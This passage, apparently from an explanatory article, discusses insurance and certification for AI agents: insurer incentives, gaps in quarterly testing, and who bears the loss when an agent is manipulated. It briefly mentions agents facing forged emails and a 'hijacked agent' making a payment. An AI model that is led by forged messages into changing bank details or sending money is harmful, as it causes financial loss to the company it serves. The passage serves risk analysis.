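Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to check agents before they fail, and an insurer that writes a weak standard should eventually pay for it in claims. But AIUC also benefits when more companies get certified, and as a start-up it may feel pressure to certify them years before large claims arrive. Quarterly tests can also miss a model update released the week after a test.

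A certificate for the provider's agent might also be weak evidence of how safely the distributor uses it. The agent could resist most forged emails in testing, but the distributor might give it a tool for changing bank details and leave out the call-back. Before relying on such an insurance policy, the distributor should check whether it insures the provider or the distributor, and whether it covers the distributor's chosen tools and limits.

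No court appears to have published a decision on a claim under an insurance policy written for AI agents, and insurers don't appear to have published details of any such claim they have paid. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how often these policies pay or which logs insurers accept as proof. A company buying one can ask the insurer to answer these questions in writing, and to confirm whether "employee" in the company's crime policy includes software and whether a payment made by a hijacked agent counts as theft or as the company's own mistake.
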